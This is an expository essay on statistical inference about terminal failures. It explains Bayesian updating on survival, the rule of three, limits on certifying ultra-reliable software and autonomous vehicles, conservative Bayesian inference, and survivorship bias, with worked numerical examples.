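# Estimating the Probability of Catastrophes That End the Process Being Observed

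## What makes a failure that ends the process hard to learn from?

A terminal failure permanently stops a process and the collection of data about it. Death is terminal for a patient, extinction for a species, and sinking for a ship. Engineers, medical statisticians and insurers routinely estimate the chance of most such failures because they can observe thousands of patients or ships. The work is no longer routine when only one such process exists, as with human civilisation. People inside it can only ever observe zero terminal failures, because nobody would be left to record one.

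Most failures leave someone to record them. When a boiler breaks, a mechanic repairs it, and after some years the owner can use the dates of the breakdowns to work out how often it fails. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates why repetition helps with a coin of unknown bias that lands heads in 40% of its flips. A fairly wide range of biases fits that result after 20 flips, but only biases close to 40% fit it after 400. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial for clinicians, distinguish recurrent events in a patient's record, such as infections, from the terminal event, typically death, which prevents any more of them.

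On the scale of whole societies, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, divides hazards into endurable ones, from which the victims can recover, and terminal ones, which annihilate or irreversibly cripple them. Epidemics, earthquakes and two world wars were endurable for humankind as a whole, and such disasters came often enough for people to learn to manage them by trial and error. For terminal risks to all of humanity he calls that approach unworkable, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". (His class is slightly wider than terminal failure as defined above. He counts a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for the prisoner, who could still keep a diary.)

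The quantity to estimate for a terminal failure is its hazard rate, the chance that it happens in the next period, given survival until then. To estimate the hazard in the thirteenth month of a product's life, an engineer divides the number of units that fail in that month by only the number still working when the month began. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, describes this method. It uses the term "hazard rate" only for the first failures of things that nobody repairs, and uses "repair rate" for repairable systems. Similarly, in *How Long Do Buildings Live*, a study of building lifetimes, the hazard is the risk of demolition at a given age for a building that has stood until that age.

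### Updating on survival

Survival is evidence about the hazard, and Bayes's theorem gives the size of the effect. The theorem needs two inputs. A prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. A likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence actually observed. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, yields the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account:

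P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

These probabilities are degrees of belief. Bostrom's example is the first atomic explosion, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but he still counts it as a risk at the time, because people can only base decisions on the best estimate they have.

Suppose a process has run for 20 years without a terminal failure, and its yearly hazard is either 10% or 1%. With no reason to favour either value, we give each a prior of 1/2. If the hazard is 10%, the chance of surviving all 20 years is 0.9^20, or about 0.12.

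| Yearly hazard | Prior | Likelihood of surviving 20 years | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 | 0.061 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 | 0.409 | 0.87 |

The probability of the 10% hypothesis falls from 50% to about 13%. The chance of failure in the coming year, averaged over the two hypotheses, falls from 5.5% to about 2.2%. So we can learn something from a record with no failures, and in this case quite a lot.

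Someone who began 90% sure of the higher hazard would still be about 57% sure of it after the same twenty years. People who disagree over priors about a coin can resolve it by flipping more, but here they would have to keep surviving, which is slower and which nobody can arrange at will.

The calculation also assumes that the hazard is constant and that the list of hypotheses contains the true one. If the hazard varied, raising 0.9 to the twentieth power would make no sense. If the real hazard is 5%, the calculation still divides all belief between 10% and 1%, and the output doesn't show that both are wrong. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever happens, so Thomas asks for a prior that is "suitably 'agnostic'", meaning one that does not rule out any relevant hypothesis. This is easy for a coin, because every possible bias lies between 0 and 1 and one can spread belief over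 the whole range. It is much less clear what the full list of hypotheses would be for a process whose workings are poorly understood.

### Scarcity, selection and change

Terminal failures are hard to learn from for three separate reasons, which people often summarize as "we have no data". A solution to one may not help with another.

The most obvious difficulty is that failures are scarce. The record either contains none or ends at the first. NIST describes the general form of this problem as a paradox: a very reliable product seldom fails, so engineers struggle to collect enough failures to prove how reliable it is. Precision depends mainly on how many failures an engineer has seen, and much less on how many units were tested. According to NIST, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. A manufacturer can at least test more units, but a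 single process can fail at most once. Statisticians can use its failure-free years to put an upper bound on the hazard, but small hazards are very hard to tell apart this way. Suppose the annual hazard is either 1% or 0.1%, again with equal priors. The probability of surviving twenty years is 0.82 under the first hypothesis and 0.98 under the second, so twenty years of survival lowers the probability of the 1% hypothesis only from 50% to about 45%. Lowering it to 13%, as in the earlier example, would take about 210 years.

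Selection concerns how a record reaches its reader. Suppose a stranger presents a process that has run for twenty years without failure, and she would only have presented one that had lasted that long. The likelihood of seeing a survivor is then 1 on both hypotheses, so the posterior stays at one half and the twenty years carry no information about the hazard. Treating cases selected for having survived as typical of all cases is called survivorship bias. Unlike scarcity, this problem can't be solved by collecting more records of the same kind.

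Change means that the future process differs from the recorded one. Engineers know a mild version of this as the bathtub curve, which describes how the failure rate of most products changes over time. The rate starts high and drops quickly as defective units fail, stays flat for most of their useful life, and rises again when materials wear out. Records from the flat period are of little use for predicting when the rise will begin.

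Suppose the worked example has a third hypothesis, that the hazard was 1% for the first twenty years and is 10% from now on, and each of the three has a prior of 1/3. This hypothesis has the same likelihood as the constant 1%, 0.82, because both give the same hazard for every year so far. After the update, each of them has a probability of about 47%, and the constant 10% has about 7%. The estimated chance of failure in the coming year is then 5.8%, so after twenty years of survival it is higher than the 4% estimated for the first year. A longer record would not rule out the switch either, as long as the switch is always assumed to come just after the record ends.

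Whether to take such a hypothesis seriously depends on its prior probability, not on the number of safe years. With worn bearings, there is a physical reason to expect the switch. With the risks Bostrom has in mind, the reason is that many of the gravest stem from technologies that don't exist yet, so humanity's past record comes from a process that differs in the relevant respect. He makes an exception for hazards that also occur in milder forms, since small meteor impacts, for example, help to quantify large ones. But he thinks most of the serious risks have no precedent.

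### Censoring and truncation

Statisticians have exact terms for two ways in which data on failures can be incomplete, and both apply here.

Censoring occurs when a case is in the data but observation stopped before it failed. Suppose a city keeps a file on every house built in 1950 and ends the study this year. A house that is still standing has no demolition date, but we know from the file that it lasted at least until now. Truncation occurs when cases that failed are missing from the data altogether, and their number is unknown. If a visitor without such a file records the age of every house she sees in the old quarter, her list omits the houses that fell down centuries ago, and she cannot tell from it how many there were.

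Ignoring censoring and ignoring truncation bias survival estimates in opposite directions. In a simulation by Alligon and colleagues, the true median time to the event was 25 years. Dropping the censored cases, about a third of the total, gave a median of about 22, because cases that outlast a study tend to be long-lived. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for censored data, keeps each case in the calculation for as long as it was under observation, and it gave 25.1. In a second simulation, 42% of the cases had their event before anyone began to follow them, so they never entered the data. Ignoring that truncation made survival look longer than it was. A researcher who knows when each case came under observation can correct for this by counting the case as at risk only from then on.

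A process that is still running is a censored case. If someone has followed it from the start and would have recorded its failure, its twenty safe years enter the calculation as they did in the table above. In that case, censoring alone introduces no bias, though it leaves little evidence. Truncation is a more serious concern because the correct likelihood then depends on how the surviving cases came to be in the data, which may be impossible to determine from the data alone.

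### Where the observer stands

How much of this applies depends on where the observer stands, and three positions are worth keeping apart.

The easiest position to learn from is outside the process, with data on every case. According to NIST, reliability methods began as a tool for nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers. When a ship sinks, the insurer records the loss and adjusts next year's premium. For an outside observer, a terminal failure is one more data point, so the NIST handbook can sensibly treat a catastrophic failure the same as a part that drifts slightly out of specification. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher named David randomly picks ten young people who eat a Mediterranean diet and follows them. If all ten live to 100, he has good evidence that the diet is healthy.

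An observer can also be outside the process but have data only on survivors. In Thomas's main version of the example, David looks for ten centenarians who eat this diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack in a hundred years. He has learned little or nothing about the diet, since he would presumably have found some such centenarians even if it were quite unhealthy. In practice there is no sharp line between this position and the first. The French registry of immune deficiencies that Alligon and colleagues work with held more than 8,500 patients in June 2022, of whom 1,563 had died. Its goal since 2005 has been to include everyone diagnosed, but it still lacks patients who died before being diagnosed.

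The last position is inside a single process that has survived so far. Thomas gives the example of Jack, who belongs to the latest in a long line of generations, any of which a supervolcano might have prevented from existing. Jack has only his own case to study. He did not choose it from a set of survivors, but he could not have found that it had ended. The dispute is over whether he resembles the David who chose his subjects young or the one who sought out centenarians. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, hold that nobody can infer from Earth's long survival that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers necessarily find themselves in places that escaped. Thomas replies that long survival is still evidence of a low rate. He compares Jack with a Martian who faces no extinction risk and would have been there to see Earth's end, and he argues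 that the two should reach the same estimate. The dispute is known as the anthropic shadow, after the past catastrophes that no present observer could find in their own history. Even if Thomas is right, Jack still has only one case and no guarantee that the volcano will behave as it has in the past.

When tests produce no failures, reliability engineers run the parts hotter or at a higher voltage until some break. They then need a model of the physics to translate the result back to normal use. In NIST's example, a part at 125°C ages 133 times as fast as at 25°C if the activation energy of the chemical reaction that destroys it is 0.5 electronvolts, and 17,597 times as fast if it is 1.0. The same test results can therefore give lifetime estimates that differ more than a hundredfold, depending on this one constant. So even when failures are easy to produce, counting them is not always enough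 without some knowledge of why they happen. A process that exists only once cannot be tested this way, because there is no other copy to break. It remains an open question whether experience that so far contains only survival can yield the probability of a terminal failure, and whether a bound on the risk must come from knowledge of the mechanism when there is no experience at all, as before the first use of a new technology.

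## How much does a failure-free record show?

To study scarcity alone, suppose there is no selection or change. An observer has watched a process from its first trial, would have noticed any failure, and would have reported the record whatever it showed. A trial may be a flight, a year of operation, or an emergency in which a protection system must act. Each trial has the same chance of failure, p, regardless of earlier trials, and n trials have passed without a failure. Even in this favourable case, it takes few trials to rule out large values of p but very many to rule out small ones.

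### The rule of three

The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A statistician who wants an upper bound on p looks for the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An analyst can bound the yearly hazard, p, by finding the value at which a failure-free record would have a 5% chance of occurring. Any larger p would make the record even less likely, so she rejects it and states with 95% confidence that p is no larger than this value. After 20 safe years, the bound is 13.9%.

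A shortcut works for longer records. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 trials it gives 3%, against an exact value of 2.95%. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same multiples for an international standard on safety-related electronics. To show with 95% confidence that a protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, an engineer needs a record of 30,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, the engineer needs 46,000. Short records give weak bounds. The 24 Space Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident could support a bound of only about 12% per flight at 95% confidence.

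*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, explains that 95% confidence in a bound means the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the failure rate were above the bound. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that p lies below the bound, but a probability for p requires a prior. Even specialists sometimes conflate the two. Ladkin and Littlewood, for example, describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the requirement.

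The bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of the record, so supporting a very low target takes a very long record. A common requirement for civil aircraft flight-control systems is no more than one failure in 10^9 hours. By the rule of three, supporting that at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. A thousand identical units running at the same time would still need about 340 years.

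### How much rests on the prior

With no failures in the record, the probability of failure on the next trial depends heavily on the prior. The usual starting point is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes, the posterior weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The chance that the next m trials also succeed is the average of (1 − p)^m under those weights:

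P(m more successes) = ∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For a single further trial, this is Laplace's rule of succession. After 100 successes, it gives a 1/102 chance that the next trial fails.

The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. It has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to the record, so the chance of failure is 0.5/101, or 1/202.

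Suppose someone assigns probability 1/2 to failure being impossible and spreads the other 1/2 uniformly over failure rates from 0 to 1. A record of 100 trials without failure has probability 1 if failure is impossible, and an average probability of 1/101 under the uniform distribution. The record therefore lowers the probability that failure is possible from 1/2 to 1/102. If failure is possible, the chance of it on the next trial is also 1/102, so the overall chance of failure on the next trial is 1/102 × 1/102, or 1/10,404.

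| Prior | Chance of failure on trial 101 | Chance of surviving 100 more trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 102 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 202 | 71% |
| Half "failure is impossible", half uniform | 1 in 10,404 | 99.5% |

The same hundred successes give answers that differ a hundredfold. The priors agree much more closely about Thomas's coin. If 8 of its first 20 flips land heads, the uniform prior gives a 40.9% chance of heads on the next flip, and the Jeffreys prior gives 40.5%. A single failure would also have refuted the hypothesis that failure is impossible, leaving the person who considered it with the uniform prior. The disagreement persists only because nothing has failed yet. The uniform prior is not a neutral choice among the three, since before any trials it gives a 99% probability that the failure rate is above 1%.

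Setting m equal to n in the formula gives (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half. In continuous time, with a uniform prior over the failure rate, the chance of surviving a further period s after a clean record of length t is t/(t + s). A system that has run for t hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure, a result that Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, takes from his earlier work with Lorenzo Strigini. Being 99% sure of surviving a given period requires a clean record 99 times as long. But the even chance depends on the uniform prior as much as on the record, as the last column of the table shows.

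### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants met these limits in practice. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), is the most thorough account of attempts to get round them. It considers a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most 10^-9, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10^10 hours. Engineers testing one copy until it fails should expect to wait about 1.14 million years. With ten copies, about as many as budgets usually allow, the expected wait is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years.

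Observing a single failure gives little evidence of whether a system is reliable enough. In one example, a test that ends at the first failure has a better than even chance of accepting a system that is ten times worse than required. In another, to reject such a system 99% of the time, the test must continue until the third failure, which takes about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

One proposed way to shorten the testing is the reliability-growth model. Programmers run the software until it fails, fix the bug, run it again, and extrapolate the improving trend. Butler and Finelli apply such a model to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second would need a failure chance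 below 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. If the line stayed straight, removing 23 bugs would achieve that. However, the last of those bugs would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take some 340,000 years of running (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. So the model saves far too little testing, even if it holds at failure rates where nobody has checked it.

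Littlewood explains that debugging has diminishing returns because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. Later bugs are rarer and take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In IBM data that he cites, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of use.

He also makes a more basic objection, that a fix can introduce a new fault and the record from before the fix can't show how bad that fault is. He therefore recommends treating the program after a fix as a new one and counting only its failure-free running since then. In an earlier paper, Littlewood and David Wright had argued for a stricter rule, which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing. That rule still doesn't allow for a fix that makes the program worse. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability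 Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reproduce the numbers. Under a uniform prior, a program must handle 4,602 demands without failure to have a 99% chance of handling the next 46. If it fails once during that test, the stricter rule raises the total to 9,229. Starting afresh after the fix always requires fewer demands in total, and only about half as many if the failure came early.

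Another proposal is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system acts on a majority vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in 10^12 executions. At one execution per second, the system then has about a 10^-8 chance of failing per hour. This figure depends on the assumption of independence rather than on a hundred million hours of testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli calculate that without that assumption, the hourly chance could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

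Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood gives one reason: some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail too, even if the teams never spoke to each other. Finding no joint failures, however, would be only weak evidence of independence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the real rate of joint failures is one in 10^7 hours, several hundred times what independence implies. Engineers could test for a hundred years and would most likely see none. They could then easily conclude that the versions fail independently and greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

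Butler and Finelli end with an unattractive choice between lowering the requirement to a level that engineers can test and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment.

### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini published a similar argument in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much evidence other than test results can strengthen a claim. Littlewood's later paper examines the main kinds of such evidence, and each adds some support, but much less than would be needed to show that a requirement of 10^-9 is met.

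Certification rules have relied most on evidence about the quality of the development process. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary, but finds surprisingly little data on how reliably the software from any given process has run. Even good data would give only an average over many programs, and the one in question might be worse than average. A mathematical proof can in principle show that a program has no faults relative to its specification. But the specification may not capture what the engineers need, or the proof may contain an error, in which case it leaves the failure rate completely unknown.

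The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England shows what combining such evidence achieved in practice. Its software-based protection system had to shut the reactor down on demand, and the original target was one failure in 10,000 demands. Assessors had evidence from the development process, intensive testing and the largest software analysis of its kind at the time, though some of the more complex code defied the analysis. The consensus was that all this supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, ten times weaker than the target. (That turned out to be enough after a fresh look at the safety of the whole plant.)

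Littlewood sees promise in one design, which pairs a complex main system with a backup so simple that engineers can hope to prove it free of faults. Suppose tests support a failure chance of 10^-4 per demand for the main system, and the engineers put the probability that the backup is imperfect at 10^-2. At worst, an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. If imperfection in the backup is independent of failures in the main system, the chance that both fail on a given demand is therefore at most 10^-6. Supporting that bound by direct testing at 99% confidence would take 4.6 million demands without a failure. Littlewood finds this kind of independence more plausible than independent failures of two complex programs, because it concerns whether the backup contains any fault. To use the bound, the engineers must still justify the 10^-2 figure.

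All of this limits what people can know before a system enters service. The system may still be very reliable, and Littlewood notes that the service records of recent civil aircraft had supported the claims about their reliability. But equally competent engineers had been wrong, as with the Ariane 5 rocket.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors rarely have beliefs detailed enough to specify a full probability curve over failure rates. If they pick a curve for convenience, its shape adds assumptions they can't defend. Zhao and colleagues warn that with few or no failures in the data, the result can depend heavily on those assumptions. Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to specify less about their beliefs, and Zhao and colleagues use it to study how far an autonomous vehicle must drive before one can trust it.

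The assessor first states only the beliefs she can justify. In the main example, she is 90% confident that the vehicle meets an engineering goal of 1.09 × 10^-10 fatalities per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers in the United States in 2013. She also states that no vehicle can have a rate below 10^-15, because tyres and engines can fail however good the software is. She does not specify how her belief is distributed within those limits.

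Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The next step is to find the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim she wants to make, which here is that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. For a record without fatalities, this worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the engineering goal, because that is the highest failure rate that still meets the goal and so gains least from a clean record. It puts the other 10% at the human rate or just above it, where the claim is only just false and a clean record does least to rule out that failure rate.

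Finally, she updates this worst prior on the test results and reports the posterior. If θ is her prior confidence, ε the engineering goal and b the human rate, then after n miles without a fatality her confidence in the claim is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives 69 million miles. If she had started out only 10% confident that the goal was met, she would need 476 million miles.

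A widely cited RAND Corporation study used the classical method and found that the same claim takes 275 million fatality-free miles, which is the rule of three with the human rate as p. The conservative method can therefore require fewer miles or more than the classical one. With a prior confidence of one half, its formula gives about 273 million miles, so RAND's figure is roughly what someone undecided about whether the engineering goal has been met would need.

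The saving at 90% is smaller than it looks. Before the first mile on a public road, this assessor was already 90% confident that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than human drivers. The 69 million miles then raise her confidence in the much weaker claim, that it is at least as safe as human drivers, from 90% to 95%. Most of that final confidence comes from whatever justified the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, verification of simple safety subsystems, and the fraction of similarly verified systems that proved free of faults in long use. That fraction isn't available for a process with no comparable predecessors. Her stated beliefs also prevent her from claiming a rate below the engineering goal, however many failure-free miles the vehicle completes.

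Once people die in testing, the required distances become much longer. RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues assume 43 deaths, about the number expected over that distance, and the conservative method with 90% prior confidence then requires 79 billion miles. This calculation can't be done for terminal failures, because the first one ends the record.

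Salako and Muhammad (2025) measure how much the choice of prior can contribute. They start from the uniform prior, which required 4,602 clean demands for a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They then keep only the probabilities it gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that matches those three probabilities requires 46,861 clean demands. It puts almost all its probability at a failure rate of roughly 1 in 4,200, by a calculation from their formula. That rate is low enough that a long clean record rules it out only slowly, but high enough to give about a 1% chance of failure in the next 46 demands. Nearly all of the uniform prior's tenfold advantage therefore came from its smooth shape, which few assessors could justify.

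Their results also cover software that may have no faults. As the number of future demands grows without limit, the worst-case chance of surviving them all falls to the smallest posterior probability that the software is fault-free. Suppose an assessor starts with a 90% probability that the software is fault-free and doesn't specify how the other 10% is spread across failure rates. The worst-case chance of surviving forever then stays at 90%, however long the record, because the other 10% might lie at failure rates too low for the record to count against them. To get above 90%, she would need a reason to rule out very small but positive failure rates.

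### When the record itself is unreliable

The analysis so far assumes that every failure would have been recorded. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on perfect detection for this reason, and warn that one failure can mask another. Missed failures weaken the bound. For example, if observers notice each failure with probability one half, a record of n trials with no noticed failures gives an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of noticed failures, but 6/n on the true rate.

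A record can also be accurate but too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or overrides it. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, but many logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad extend conservative Bayesian inference to cover an assessor who doesn't know which failures were which. They find that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Zhao and colleagues had described a related mistake, in which an assessor finds the worst prior for one claim and reuses it for another. No prior is the worst for every claim, so any error from reusing one is towards optimism.

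A record with no failures has no failure types to leave out, so the 2026 result matters mainly for records of milder failures, from which people may hope to learn about fatal ones. Another weakness of these records is that a safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on the model. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are credible enough and don't analyse errors in them.

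These estimates also assume that trials are independent. If failures cluster, a thousand clean trials in a row may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. The 2025 paper cites Salako and Zhao, who found that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conservative results.

### When the system or its surroundings change

A failure-free record is evidence about one system in one environment. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical application and has logs of about 10^8 hours without a relevant failure, far more than the rule of three requires. They stress that this record applies to the new application only if the distribution of inputs is exactly the same, not merely similar. Some programs, for example, stop doing their critical job when a particular combination of inputs puts them into maintenance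 mode. The maintainers' logs would normally omit these episodes. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even if its inputs otherwise match the old ones. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

If no part of an old record carries over, the count restarts at zero with every new version, which is a particular problem for AI systems that developers soon replace. But people usually have some reason to think that a new version is no worse than the old one, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how the mileage required depends on the strength of that belief. Suppose the old version of a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers. If the assessor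 is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. It can need more because she started out 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal, whereas for the new one she has only a belief about how the two compare.

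A longer record for the old version helps at first, but beyond some point it makes the new version harder to approve. The assessor's 20% doubt includes the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one falls just short of the human standard. An almost perfect vehicle would be expected to have an extremely long clean record, so each further mile the old version drives without a failure makes that possibility more probable. The new version then has to drive more miles to rule it out.

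## When does looking only at survivors mislead?

An engineer who has watched a system since its first trial knows about every failure, but someone who inspects machines that are already ten years old may know nothing about the ones that broke down before then.

Suppose a factory builds 1,000 units that look identical. Half are sturdy, with a yearly hazard of 1%, and half are fragile, with a yearly hazard of 20%. These hazards never change, and nobody repairs or replaces a unit that fails. On average, the batch then shrinks like this:

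| Age in years | Sturdy units left | Fragile units left | Total | Average hazard in the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 495 | 400 | 895 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 475 | 164 | 639 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 452 | 54 | 506 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 409 | 6 | 415 | 1.3% |

After ten years about 506 units survive, and the average hazard has fallen from 10.5% to about 3%, although no unit has become safer. Most of the fragile units have failed, so their share of the survivors has dropped from half to about a tenth.

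The 3% figure is correct for the survivors. About 15 of the 506 will fail in the eleventh year, so someone who buys one at random has a 3% chance of getting one that fails that year. The figure is too low for a new unit from the same factory, which has a 10.5% chance of failing in its first year.

A buyer who sees only the survivors' service histories can make a much larger mistake by treating them as ordinary failure-free records. She would count zero failures in about 5,060 unit-years, and the rule of three would give her an upper bound of 0.06% a year. That is a fiftieth of the survivors' real average hazard and far below even the sturdy units' 1%, so it is too low for every unit the factory has made.

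### A falling rate with no improvement

Frank Proschan found a falling rate of this kind in the times between successive failures of air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet aircraft (*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, 1963, reprinted in *Technometrics* in 2000). When he pooled the data, a system seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure. But each aircraft, analysed separately, had a constant failure rate, and some had higher rates than others.

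Proschan's sample included every failure, and the pooled data left out only which aircraft each one came from. Long stretches without a failure came mostly from the more reliable aircraft, so the pooled failure rate fell as the stretches grew longer. An airline that trusted the pooled rate would have concluded that its systems improved with running time, when none of them did.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, show how widely this can happen. Their examples are constructed, and most of them mix just two groups with different hazards. If π(x) is the first group's share of the survivors at age x, the hazard of the whole population is the average of the two groups' hazards, weighted by their current shares:

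μ(x) = π(x) × μ₁(x) + [1 − π(x)] × μ₂(x)

In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 80% of a population has a constant hazard of 6% a year and the other 20% has a constant hazard of 1%. The population's hazard starts at 5% and, by their formula, falls to about 1.4% by year 75. Here too, the data include every death, and the analyst is missing only who was frail. Vaupel and Yashin apply the same reasoning to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. Each prisoner's risk may decline, or there may be two groups, one reformed and one incorrigible, whose risks stay the same.

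The average hazard can even fall while the danger to individuals grows. In another of their examples, 5% of the population is immune and everyone else has a hazard that rises by 0.2 percentage points a year. The average hazard peaks at about 6.4% around year 44 and then falls to about 1% by year 75. By then most survivors are immune, but the few who are not have a hazard of 15%.

A falling rate caused by selection responds differently to intervention than one caused by real improvement. Suppose better maintenance halves the hazard of the factory's fragile units for ten years, after which it returns to 20%. About 627 units then survive the decade instead of 506, but their average hazard in the eleventh year is 6.3% instead of 3%, because more of the fragile ones are still running. Vaupel and Yashin describe a medical version in which doctors save frail children and observed death rates at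 later ages rise as a result. This can make it look as though the doctors who treat older patients are becoming less effective.

Survivors can also be in more danger than new units. Vaupel and Yashin consider a machine with two components that fail independently, at rates of 10% and 5% a year, and that runs as long as either works. A new machine has less than a 0.5% chance of failing in its first year, because both components would have to fail. After about 14 years, the machine's failure rate exceeds the better component's 5%, and it peaks at about 5.5% around year 28. A machine that old has probably lost one component already. An owner who checks only whether the machine still runs would see the same unbroken record with one working component as with two.

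### What flawless histories leave open

Survivors' histories alone do not reveal even the 3% figure. Three very different batches could have left the buyer with the same 506 units:

| Original batch | Survivors at ten years | Survivors' hazard next year | Hazard of a new unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 sturdy | 506 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 sturdy, 500 fragile | 506 | 3% | 10.5% |
| 4,710 fragile | 506 | 20% | 20% |

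In each case she finds 506 ten-year-old units that have never failed. The batches differ in how many units were lost (54 in the first and about 4,200 in the last), but she doesn't know how many were lost from any batch.

The likelihood shows why no cleverer analysis of these histories would help. As with the stranger who presents only processes that have lasted, a clean history has a likelihood of 1 for any hazard below 100%, so her prior stays unchanged. A sample of 50,000 survivors would tell her no more about the hazard than a sample of 506. (Whether this also applies to an observer inside the process is a separate dispute.)

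### How to repair the estimate

The simplest correction is to find out how many units there were at the start. If the buyer learns that the factory built 1,000 units, she knows that 494 failed and that a new one has about a 51% chance of lasting ten years. She still doesn't know when the failures happened. If she assumes a constant hazard, she gets 6.6% a year, which is too low for a new unit and too high for a survivor. If she also had the date of each failure, she could see that about 105 units failed in the first year, which gives the 10.5% rate for new units.

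An upper limit on the starting number also helps. If the factory cannot have built more than 2,000 units, at least a quarter of them lasted ten years, and the buyer can rule out the batch of 4,710.

Researchers who study investment funds use this repair. Funds that disappear tend to have performed badly, so an average over existing funds overstates performance. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995) follow every fund on a list of those that existed at the end of 1976. The list matters because it was compiled before anyone knew which funds would do well. When one fund merges into another, they use the merger terms to work out what its investors received.

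Another correction, for delayed entry, doesn't require the starting number of units, but it does require the date when observation of each unit began. Alligon and colleagues apply it to patient registries. Suppose an inspector begins to follow the 639 units still running at age five and sees 133 of them fail before age ten. The correction counts only the time after she began observing, which gives 133 failures in about 2,880 unit-years. The resulting hazard of 4.6% a year is correct for units between five and ten years old. If she also counted each unit's first five years, she would have about 6,080 unit-years and a hazard of only 2.2%. That estimate is too low because the added years were bound to be free of failures, since a unit that failed in them would never have entered her sample. To learn about younger units, she has to follow some from an earlier age.

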